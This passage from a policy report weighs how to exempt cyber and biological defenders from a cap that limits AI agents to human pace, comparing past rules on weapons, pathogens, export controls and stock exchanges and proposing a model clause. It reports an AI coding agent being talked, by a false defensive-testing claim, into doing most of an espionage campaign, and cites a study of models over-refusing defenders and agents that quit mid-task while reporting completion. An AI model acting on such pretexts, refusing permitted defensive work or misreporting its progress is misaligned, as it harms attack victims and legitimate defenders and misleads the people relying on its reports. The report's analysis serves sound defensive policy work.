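| Yearly chance of a swarm, without and with the cap | 10% and 2% | 20% and 5% (−$3 billion) | 10% and 8% (+$36 billion) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $1 million (−$2 billion) | $20 million (+$39 billion) |
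| Chance of a loss of control that kills everyone | No change | Falls by one in a million (−$62 billion) | Rises by one in a million (+$98 billion) |

A change in any of the seven inputs can reverse whether the cap lowers or raises total risk. Regulators can influence the success rate and the vaccine delay by how they write the rule. If an exemption kept the success rate at 10% and removed the vaccine delay, the same cap would lower expected harm by $44 billion, provided attackers could not use the exemption. Investigators could reduce uncertainty about compliance by recording which models attackers used and how they got access.

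## How earlier rules exempted defensive work

Lawmakers have written exemptions for defensive work since at least the 1970s. Six rules, on subjects from nerve gas to share trading, each restricted a risky activity but included an exemption meant for people who protect others from it. Some of these exemptions let offenders avoid the restrictions, and others delayed the defenders they were meant to help.

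### Ship and base defences

The U.S. Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human input once switched on. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops use it.

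Some defensive weapons are exempt from this senior review. To qualify, a weapon must have an operator who can step in and stop it, and it must attack equipment, not people. If it protects a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle, it must be for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one. This last condition doesn't apply to a weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle or vessel on deployment.

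The standard example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic when more missiles are coming in than a person could track (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, says such weapons are exempt because the ordinary reviews already ensure they are safe.

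The exemption removes only the extra layer of approval. An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review, and its design must still allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials decide whether a weapon is exempt long before any attack, based on how they intend to use it. They must document any decision to exempt a weapon, and a commander who wants to use it in some other way needs specific approval.

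Outsiders can hardly check any of this. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it was unclear who decides whether a weapon needs the senior review. It also quoted a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo that review. That could mean the exemptions were so broad that they left nothing to review, or that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it. The Pentagon would not discuss particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

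Inspecting the hardware would not show whether a weapon is exempt either. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although its maker said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and the same drone could be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on its orders.

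The exemption has also grown. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 version covered only the defence of crewed bases and the onboard defence of crewed vehicles and ships. The 2023 version added weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. One analyst told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, as long as it shot only at equipment.

Congress has responded by requiring more information. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists an annual report on autonomous weapons, due until 2029, and a requirement to tell Congress about any waiver of the senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can grant a waiver for "urgent military need". According to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Pentagon must report each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons and expected duration. Weapons that meet the defensive exemption need no waiver,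 so the waiver-reporting requirement does not cover them.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who said that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop". Horowitz says the directive does not require this. He thinks such misreadings have held back weapons that the directive allows, so a poorly understood exemption can slow defenders even when it is worded broadly.

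The rest of the approval process can still delay defensive work that is exempt from one review. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to shorten the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. Many of these weapons are plainly defensive, and the delays come from ordinary procurement.

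### Biological weapons: a test of purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Its first article, in the text published by NTI, a security think tank, bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine.

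The drafters had good reasons to base the ban on purpose. Vaccine researchers need the same bacteria as weapon makers, and a limit on quantity would do little because a few cells can grow into a large batch within days. But each government judges its own purposes, and the treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries, including the United States and Russia, have a veto.

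The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly behind a civilian biotechnology organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility 13 years later, in 1992. Because the treaty judged work by its purpose, the Soviet Union could claim a permitted purpose for its laboratories, and nobody had the right to inspect them.

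Genuinely defensive work can also raise suspicion. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how well it would work. US officials called the project defensive, but some arms control experts thought it broke the Biological Weapons Convention, because the treaty's ban on devices for spreading germs has no exception for protective work.

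During the 1990s, the Ad Hoc Group of the Biological Weapons Convention drafted a protocol to add inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose secrets of its biodefence programme. The second objection is hard to answer, since an inspector who learns which diseases a country is preparing for also learns which it has neglected. Member states set up another working group on compliance in 2022, and in September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance.

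The treaty costs defenders almost no time. Researchers need no international permit before starting protective work, though national safety rules still apply.

### Chemical weapons: purpose, quantity and inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also permits work directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, but it adds limits that inspectors can measure. For all permitted purposes combined, a country may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, which include nerve agents such as sarin. That is a small amount by military standards, since Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined, but it could still kill many people.

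Further limits apply to each place that makes these chemicals.

| Place | Permitted purposes | Limit per year | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | Within the national limit of one tonne | Yes |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | More than 100 g, up to 10 kg each | Yes |
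| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical, but not protective | Less than 100 g each | No |

The last row is surprising because defensive work gets closer scrutiny than medical research. A medical researcher can make a gram of nerve agent without declaring it to international inspectors, but a researcher who wants the same amount to test gas masks must work at a declared facility. This is probably because defensive work is the most convincing cover for a weapons programme.

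Countries must declare planned production at least 90 days before the year begins. OPCW (2026), the treaty's inspectorate, reports that three countries missed the deadline for 2026. Any declared production facility is open to inspection, according to UK government guidance (2016). Inspectors had made 3,518 chemical weapons inspections by the end of August 2025 (UNIDIR, 2026), though most concerned old weapons and the plants that made them. The system was still running in autumn 2026, when the inspectorate published a notice on declarations for 2027, listed in CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*.

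The known violators of the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly did not rely on its exemption for defensive work. International investigators found that Syria, which joined in 2013, kept part of its arsenal secret and used sarin again in 2017. Britain concluded that Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies. Checking declared laboratories could not have stopped either attack. The treaty also lets any member request a short-notice inspection of an undeclared site, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

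Lists of chemicals also go out of date. The treaty's original list did not include the Novichok agents. In 2019, members added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, the first change to the list since the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

One early rule mistakenly delayed work that protected the public. Saxitoxin, a poison that builds up in shellfish, is on the list of the most dangerous chemicals, so anyone sending it abroad had to give 30 days' notice. Laboratories use tiny amounts to test seafood and diagnose poisoning, and they could not always wait a month. Since 1999, anyone sending 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic use has only had to give notice by the time of the transfer. The exemption has worked well because 5 milligrams is enough for many tests but too little to use as a weapon of war.

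The treaty's exemption for law enforcement, which has no such limit, has caused more trouble. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a powerful anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments argued for years about whether the exemption allowed such chemicals. In 2021 member states decided over Russia's objection, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that the exemption did not cover using them as aerosols.

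### The pause on gain-of-function research: permission case by case

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. It also asked researchers already funded for such work, known as gain-of-function research, to pause voluntarily. Supporters say the research helps scientists recognise dangerous mutations and develop vaccines, while critics fear that an enhanced virus could escape and start a pandemic.

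The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The test had no numerical threshold or list of approved tasks, so the decision depended on the official's judgement.

The pause soon affected defensive work on MERS, a coronavirus that was then killing about a third of people with confirmed infections. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers were adapting the virus to make mice ill so that they could test vaccines and drugs. Because mice are mammals, this counted as making the virus more harmful to mammals, although it would not necessarily have made the virus more dangerous to people.

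The National Institutes of Health (NIH) allowed some of the MERS work to resume in December 2014, about two months after the pause began. When NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, its director, Francis Collins, said that the pause had originally halted 21 projects and that ten had received exceptions, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other 11 faced a wait of up to 38 months unless researchers changed or abandoned them.

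Two months is quick for a research grant, but infections that double every 20 days grow eightfold in that time. The delay would have mattered much more if one of the paused projects had been close to producing a vaccine during a large epidemic.

The worst dispute was about which projects the pause covered. NIH was funding EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover experiments combining parts of different bat viruses, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. This condition relied on EcoHealth to report a result that would halt its own work. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one such virus became sicker, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said the viruses were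 too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have become it.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order covers any infectious agent or toxin, not just three kinds of virus. Agency heads can make exceptions but must report each one to the White House science office for review. By July, NIH had identified more than 40 projects that might be affected, including work on tuberculosis. A permanent policy was due within 120 days, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. A temporary pause can become open-ended if it lasts until officials finish a new policy.

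### Export controls on intrusion software: exempting tasks and users

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. In 2013 its members added tools for "intrusion software" to the list, hoping to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's defences, and also to take data, change data, or make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

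The members tried to protect defenders by leaving intrusion software itself uncontrolled, but they did control the systems used to create, deliver or operate it and the "technology" needed to develop it. A detailed report on a software flaw can contain that technology, because a researcher has to show how an attacker would use the flaw. A researcher who sent such a report to a foreign software maker might therefore need a licence. Under US rules, even explaining the flaw to a foreign colleague in the same office can count as an export.

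When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, many from security companies and researchers who said the rule would slow repairs. The department withdrew the plan and went back to negotiate, but some other countries had already put the controls into effect. That autumn, HP pulled out of a Tokyo contest where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them, because moving the findings across borders was legally complex.

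In December 2017 the members exempted two tasks from the controls on technology. One is vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The other is cyber incident response, which means sharing necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why. The exemption lets a researcher send a working attack to the software's maker, but does not cover selling it to a spyware company.

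The United States put its controls into effect in March 2022, with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. Under the exception, most exports of the remaining tools to most countries need no individual licence. Customers in countries such as China and Russia face stricter rules, especially if they are government customers, but the rules are looser for some private users there, including banks, insurers and hospitals. An exporter loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission.

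The exporter applies all these tests itself and risks penalties for getting them wrong. It doesn't have to wait for permission, but some cases are hard to judge. Microsoft objected that companies would have to find out whether a foreign researcher was acting for a government before working with that person. The Commerce Department kept the restriction, arguing that it was needed to keep the tools from hostile governments.

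Outsiders can seldom tell how often companies misuse the exception, because companies do not have to publish what they send. The controls have had some effect on spyware. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a company that had sold surveillance tools to several repressive governments. But such controls reach only suppliers in countries that enforce them.

### Stock-exchange speed bumps: exempting orders

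A speed bump on a stock exchange is the most literal pace limit of the six. Market makers post prices at which they will buy or sell a share. When the price changes on another exchange, they need a moment to update their offers, and very fast traders can use that moment to buy at the old price. The speed bump slows incoming orders so that market makers can update their offers first.

The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through about 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). But it applies no such delay when it updates the prices of certain orders already on the exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US exchanges, approved this arrangement in 2016.

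Cboe, another exchange operator, proposed a more selective delay for its EDGA exchange. An order that would trade immediately against a posted offer would wait up to four milliseconds, while market makers could post, change or cancel their offers without waiting. The SEC rejected the proposal in February 2020. US law forbids exchange rules that discriminate unfairly between customers or brokers, and the SEC found that Cboe had not shown its delay was narrow enough. The delay would have slowed everyone who wanted to trade at a posted price, including ordinary investors with no speed advantage, to stop a few very fast traders.

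Six months later the SEC approved a different defence from IEX, an order that automatically moves to a less exposed price when a published formula predicts that the market price is about to change. Any customer can use this order. According to IEX, the formula predicts a change for less than two seconds a day in a typical stock. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the approval in 2022. In 2025 the SEC approved an IEX options exchange with similar protections, and Citadel Securities challenged that decision too.

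The SEC thus rejected a permanent advantage for one type of order and accepted a brief protection tied to a particular situation. Both designs are easy to check without judging a trader's motives, because the exchange's computers record the time and type of every order.

A Chicago exchange had proposed an exemption based on who was trading. It would have delayed everyone except market makers who promised to post competitive prices for much of the day, which was a sensible way to tie the privilege to a duty. SEC staff approved the plan in 2017, but the commissioners put it on hold, and the exchange withdrew it in 2018 before it took effect.

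### Comparing the tests

| Rule | Test for the exemption | Who applies it | Can outsiders check it? | Delay to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Situation: supervised defence, mainly against sudden or mass attack | Military officials | Hardly | Little from the senior review; ordinary procurement can be slow |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Purpose | Each government | No | Almost none |
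| Chemical Weapons Convention | Purpose and quantity | Each government, then international inspectors | Yes, at declared sites | Advance declarations; 30 days' notice for most transfers |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | Case-by-case permission | Head of the funding agency | Partly | From about two months to 38 months |
| Intrusion software controls | Task, user and destination | The exporter | Seldom | Uncertainty for four years, until the repair |
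| Speed bumps | Type of order (refused) or situation (approved) | The SEC in advance, then the exchange's computers | Yes | None |

Outsiders can check compliance with rules based on things that leave records, such as kilograms and the times of orders. But a limit is useful only if what it measures tracks the danger. Weight tracks the danger of nerve agent, since one tonne is much less dangerous than 40,000 tonnes, but it is a poor measure for anthrax, since a gram can be grown into a kilogram. Compute and numbers of actions are easy to count too, but a few actions by a capable AI agent could do more harm than thousands by a weak one.

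The biological treaty hardly delays defenders, but it is also the clearest case of large-scale abuse. Requiring permission reduces the risk of abuse but makes defenders wait. The Phalanx and IEX's protected order largely avoid this trade-off because people approve the design in advance and the protection then works at full speed. This works because both respond to a situation that a machine or an operator can recognise, such as a swarm of missiles or an unstable price. Nobody could write a similar formula for whether a virus experiment is worth the risk.

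Much of the harm to defenders came from how the rules defined the restricted activity, before any exemption applied. The word "mammals" in the 2014 pause covered MERS research in mice, and the word "technology" in the export controls covered reports of software flaws. The US export proposal did less damage at home than it might have, because security researchers could comment before it took effect. The 2014 pause began the day the government announced it, so researchers discovered the mistakes when they lost their funding.

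Even obvious mistakes took years to fix. The saxitoxin rule lasted about two and a half years, and the intrusion software wording lasted four. A similar mistake in a pace limit on AI could hold defenders back through several generations of models. The yearly review now required for Directive 3000.09 is therefore a better schedule to copy than the decade between its first two versions.

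## Writing an exemption for cyber and biological defenders

A regulator that wants to exempt defenders from a pace limit has to decide how to recognise them. The exemption can depend on who is using an AI system, why they are using it, what the system does, what effect that has, or what is happening at the time.

### Five possible tests

| Test | Example | What an outsider can check | How it fails | How failure would show |
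|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Vetted security teams and health laboratories | Identity, company registration, certificates, past work | Attackers pass the vetting or steal an approved account; defenders nobody has heard of stay slow | Investigators trace misuse to approved accounts; invented firms pass when an auditor sends them in as a test |
| Purpose | "Work to prevent or repair harm" | Only what the user wrote down | Attackers claim to be defending | Logged actions do not match the stated purpose, usually after the harm |
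| Activity | Isolating a machine; holding a DNA order | The type of action in the log | The same action does harm elsewhere; the list omits new defensive methods | Listed actions cause outages; defenders keep asking permission for the same unlisted action |
| Effect | Reversible changes to the operator's own systems | Ownership records and tests of the undo procedure | Harm outlasts the repair | Reversals fail or take too long; outsiders complain |
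| Situation | An emergency that lapses after 14 days | The date and text of the declaration | Officials declare it too late or renew it forever | Attacks end before the declaration; renewals pile up |

An exemption based on purpose is the easiest kind to write but the hardest to enforce. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group convinced the company's coding agent that the work was defensive security testing, and the agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work in attacks on about 30 organisations. Such a group would also lie about its purpose when applying for an exemption.

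A test based on activity works only if it names a specific action. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens. An AI system doing this comparison can safely hold a suspicious order at once, since staff can release it later. Nobody can recall the DNA after delivery, so a person should decide whether to release a flagged order. An exemption for "screening DNA orders" would cover both decisions, including the dangerous one to release an order.

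Emergency exemptions suit outbreaks better than cyber intrusions. The July break-in at Hugging Face was over before OpenAI noticed it, so an emergency declaration would have come too late. An epidemic can last for months, which leaves time for a declaration to help. But AI systems that detect outbreaks have to work before anyone declares an emergency, so they need a permanent exemption.

### When defenders say they are authorised

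Commercial AI models already apply a rough purpose test when they refuse requests that look like attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such refusals block defenders. It tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I can't help".

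| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With attack terms such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack terms | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation, such as "blue team" (the defending side) | 21.8% |
| Without such a claim | 11.6% |
| With attack terms and a claim of authorisation | 50.0% |
| With attack terms but no such claim | 28.7% |

Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models most often refused requests to harden systems (43.8%) and analyse malware (34.3%), and they refused no requests to analyse logs.

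The paper's best-known figure, 2.72, is the ratio of the refusal rate for defenders who used attack terms (30.5%) to the rate for defenders who did not (11.2%). The data include no attackers, so the study cannot show whether models refuse defenders more often than attackers.

Models seemed to refuse more often when a prompt said the user was authorised. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, because people use them there. When the researchers reworded prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of this fall may be chance, since a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

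The study has other weaknesses. The percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained attack terms and about ten of these also claimed authorisation, so the 50% figure rests on roughly five refusals. The program also overcounted refusals. In a sample of 200 answers, it classed 50% as refusals, while human readers classed 35% that way. Some of the requests would also worry a careful person, such as one student's request for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network.

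Even so, the study points to a real problem for automated defence. A person can reword a refused request, but an AI agent may give up halfway and report that it has finished. Newer models have not removed the problem, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders still faced high refusal rates in August.

It is reasonable for the models not to rely on a user's claim to be a defender, given how the espionage group got its help. Any attacker can type that claim into a conversation, so someone has to verify the user beforehand and attach the permission to the account.

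### How companies vet defenders now

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that loosen safety filters for vetted users. An exemption from pace limits for such users would have to separate defenders from attackers in the same way.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that began in February 2026. In April, Anthropic offered its first Mythos Preview partners up to $100 million in credits. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that 150 more organizations joined the group in June, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the programme had verified at least 129,000 software flaws by October.

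Anthropic and OpenAI now sort applicants into tiers. The details in the table come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Review in about two days; no default limit on users |
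| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Review in about two weeks, now longer; 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | The riskiest authorised tests | Review with the US government, no target date; 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Finding flaws, incident response, checking patches | Identity checks, monitoring, legal declarations |
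| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Advanced flaw research, security testing | The same, for a specially trained model |

The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI tested its models on advanced, deliberately risky requests, such as ways to bypass a login. The ordinary model completed 1.5% of them, the same model under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and the special model under Daybreak Red completed 95.0%. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model's own training still makes it refuse most of these requests. Blue users may still get help with everyday defence, which this test didn't measure.

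By September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

Some of the rules could hinder a defender in a crisis. A hospital that applies to Anthropic during a ransomware attack will wait about two days, far too long to stop the intruder from spreading. If a company in the Red Team tier adds a 76th user on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. Approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work. An exemption should let defenders enrol in advance and ensure that a clerical mistake does not cut off a whole team's access.

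Approval also covers only an organisation's own systems by default. A security firm that wants to use the model for its clients needs a separate approval for each service, which takes about a week. This matters because, as Lohn points out, the organisation under attack is often not the one defending it. A small clinic with no security staff depends on a contractor, so an exemption that covered only the clinic would not help it.

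### Who gets left out

Large American organisations got access first. In June, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) found that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Union had access or had been offered it, while most other governments and central banks had neither. Even CISA, the US cyber defence agency, got full access only in June, about two months after the launch, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that other organisations spent those two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

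Access has widened since then, but where an organisation is based and whom it serves can still count against it. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These precautions are sensible, but they exclude some honest defenders because of their country's laws.

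Governments can withdraw access too. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. An exemption that names approved users protects them only while the supplier is allowed to serve them.

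Small organisations struggle instead with paperwork. A small security-testing firm can join Anthropic's Red Team tier without a recognised accreditation, but only if it has existed for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for Defense Access as individuals, but they need a paid account.

Both companies have put money into closing the gap. OpenAI has committed $1 billion, mostly in subsidised access, to organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks, starting in the United States. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for open-source security. Even with subsidised access, though, a water utility without a security engineer may have nobody to act on what the model finds.

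Defenders who are left out can still download a model, as Hugging Face did in July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff used AI to do in hours an analysis that would normally take days, and that the stolen passwords in the evidence never left the company. A pace limit on anyone running AI agents would remove this fallback too, unless the exemption covered defenders who had never applied to a supplier.

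### A screening example

Vetting is never perfect. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Whether imperfect vetting is good enough depends on how much harm an attacker could do with the exemption.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for an exemption from a human-pace cap and 20 of them are attackers. The check passes 95% of defenders and 10% of attackers.

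| Applicants | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 980 defenders | 931 | 49 |
| 20 attackers | 2 | 18 |

One in 467 of the people admitted is an attacker. The exemption does more harm than good if each admitted attacker does more than about 465 times as much extra harm as the exemption saves each admitted defender. Extra harm means harm that the attacker could not have done with a downloaded model. If faster work saves each defender $20,000 a year, the total saving is $18.6 million, and the break-even point is about $9.3 million of extra harm per attacker.

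A stricter check might pass 80% of defenders and 2% of attackers, admitting 784 defenders and, on average, 0.4 attackers. It is better than the first check if each attacker would do more than about $1.8 million of harm, and it remains worthwhile up to $39 million. Below $1.8 million, the stricter check costs more by slowing defence than it saves by preventing attacks. The right strictness therefore depends on what the exemption allows, which is a good reason to have tiers.

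Attackers can also reapply, since Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, about 13 of the 20 attackers would get in within ten attempts, and the break-even harm would fall to about $1.5 million even if all 980 defenders eventually passed. A good reviewer would notice repeated applications, but an attacker can apply under a new name.

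Others will not apply at all. If each of the 931 approved defenders has a 0.5% chance a year of losing control of their account, attackers will hijack almost five accounts a year on average, more than twice the number of attackers who got through the vetting. This lowers the break-even harm in the first example to about $2.8 million. The risk of hijacking also explains why OpenAI now requires individual users to have hardware security keys, and why Anthropic makes its customers replace or give up long-lived access keys.

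Fortune (2026) reports that an early failure of this kind happened in April, when an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked details of the company's past practices to guess where the model was. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. Checking every customer's identity would not have stopped this, because the weakness was in a supplier's systems.

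The figures look much worse for biology. Suppose an exemption gave each admitted attacker a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people. At $10 million a life, the expected harm would be $100 million per attacker. With either check, the exemption would then do more harm than good unless faster work saved each defender far more than $20,000. Biological exemptions therefore need either much stricter vetting or much narrower permissions. Anthropic's programme can't serve as a model, because it loosens only the cyber safeguards and keeps the biological ones in every tier.

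Nobody knows the true pass rates, but auditors could estimate them by submitting applications from invented companies to see how many pass, and by re-examining a random sample of refusals to see how many came from honest defenders.

### A model clause

Some defensive actions are safe enough to exempt no matter who takes them. This clause would exempt reversible actions on an operator's own systems from a cap that limits AI to human pace.

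> An AI system may act before a person reviews the action if (a) the action changes only systems that the operator owns, or manages under a contract that expressly allows an AI system to take this action without prior review; (b) the operator can undo the action within four hours, has tested doing so in the past 90 days, and has no reason to expect the interruption to endanger anyone; (c) a named manager has approved this type of action in advance, for no more than 100 machines an hour; and (d) the action does not create attack code or biological designs, or send data to outsiders. The operator must record each action, and the evidence for it, in a log that the AI system cannot alter. A person must review each action, or each group of related actions, within 24 hours. If the review is late, the system may take no more actions of that type until someone completes it. This exemption ends after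 12 months unless the regulator renews it. Before renewal, the regulator must publish how many actions operators reported, how many were mistaken, and how many they could not undo in time.

The numbers are starting points, and a regulator should change them as evidence comes in. The exemption depends mainly on the work's effect, with a list of approved activities as a second barrier. Purpose doesn't affect eligibility, so an attacker gains nothing by lying about it.

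The later review should not create the dangerous queue that a human-pace cap can, because the system has already acted and a reviewer can deal with 60 isolations from one attack together. Reviewers may still approve everything without reading it. An operator could test for this by adding a few deliberately mistaken entries to the review list and seeing whether anyone objects.

### Three test cases

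**Isolating a laptop.** An agent detects signs of password theft on an employee's laptop and disconnects it. The company owns the laptop and can reconnect it in minutes, so the clause allows the action if a manager has approved it in advance. An intruder might deliberately set off alarms to disconnect staff, but the limit of 100 machines an hour contains the damage. That limit could be too low if ransomware were spreading quickly through a company with 50,000 laptops. A manager would then have to authorise a wider shutdown, but could do so in a single decision. Disconnecting a laptop that controls a patient's infusion pump would fail condition (b).

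**Pushing a patch to millions of machines.** A software company's agent writes a security patch to send to every customer. Customers usually accept automatic updates when they install a program, so a loosely worded ownership test would allow the patch. Condition (a) requires more than that acceptance, and the patch also exceeds the limit in condition (c). It may fail condition (b) as well, since a faulty update like CrowdStrike's can leave staff repairing computers by hand. Under the clause, the agent could install the patch on up to 100 of the company's own computers and collect the results. A person would then approve the wider release. If attackers were already using the flaw, someone on call could approve it within minutes, a small delay compared with the risk of crashing millions of machines.

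**Disabling an attacker's server.** An agent traces an intrusion to a server abroad and could shut it down. The clause forbids the shutdown because the operator doesn't own the server. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so the server might belong to a school or a clinic. An automatic counter-attack on the agents that broke into Hugging Face might have hit OpenAI's systems. The agent may still block all traffic between the server and its own network. That protects the operator but not the attacker's other victims, so staff should also warn the server's host and the police. Lohn notes that national governments have the authority and capacity to enter rivals' networks. The decision to disable the server should stay with them.

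### Adapting the clause to biology

The clause would let a DNA company's AI system hold a suspicious order, because staff can release it within four hours. It would not let the system ship a flagged order. For DNA orders, the regulator would replace the limit of 100 machines an hour with a limit on held orders, so that a fault could not stop every laboratory's supplies at once.

A test of effect does not work for vaccine design. When an AI system refines an antigen, it changes only files on the laboratory's own computers, which staff can delete. But if the design is dangerous, deleting the files does not make people who have read it forget it. Condition (d) therefore excludes such work. Vaccine laboratories would instead need an exemption for vetted users whose design rounds reviewers have approved in advance.

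Outbreak detection needs its own wording too. Ordering tests and alerting local officials both send data to outsiders, and a health agency cannot take back an alert once officials have read it. A regulator could instead list the permitted recipients and types of test, limit how many alerts the system may send a day, and require a person to review each alert the next morning. If the limit were too low, the log would record alerts that waited overnight while cases rose, and if it were too high, officials would start to ignore the alerts.

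## Separating safety research from capabilities research

An exemption for alignment research has to sort projects before anyone knows what they will produce, because nobody can take back a research finding. An exemption for cyber defence can instead depend on whether an action is reversible. For example, a security agent that wrongly disconnects a laptop can reconnect it.

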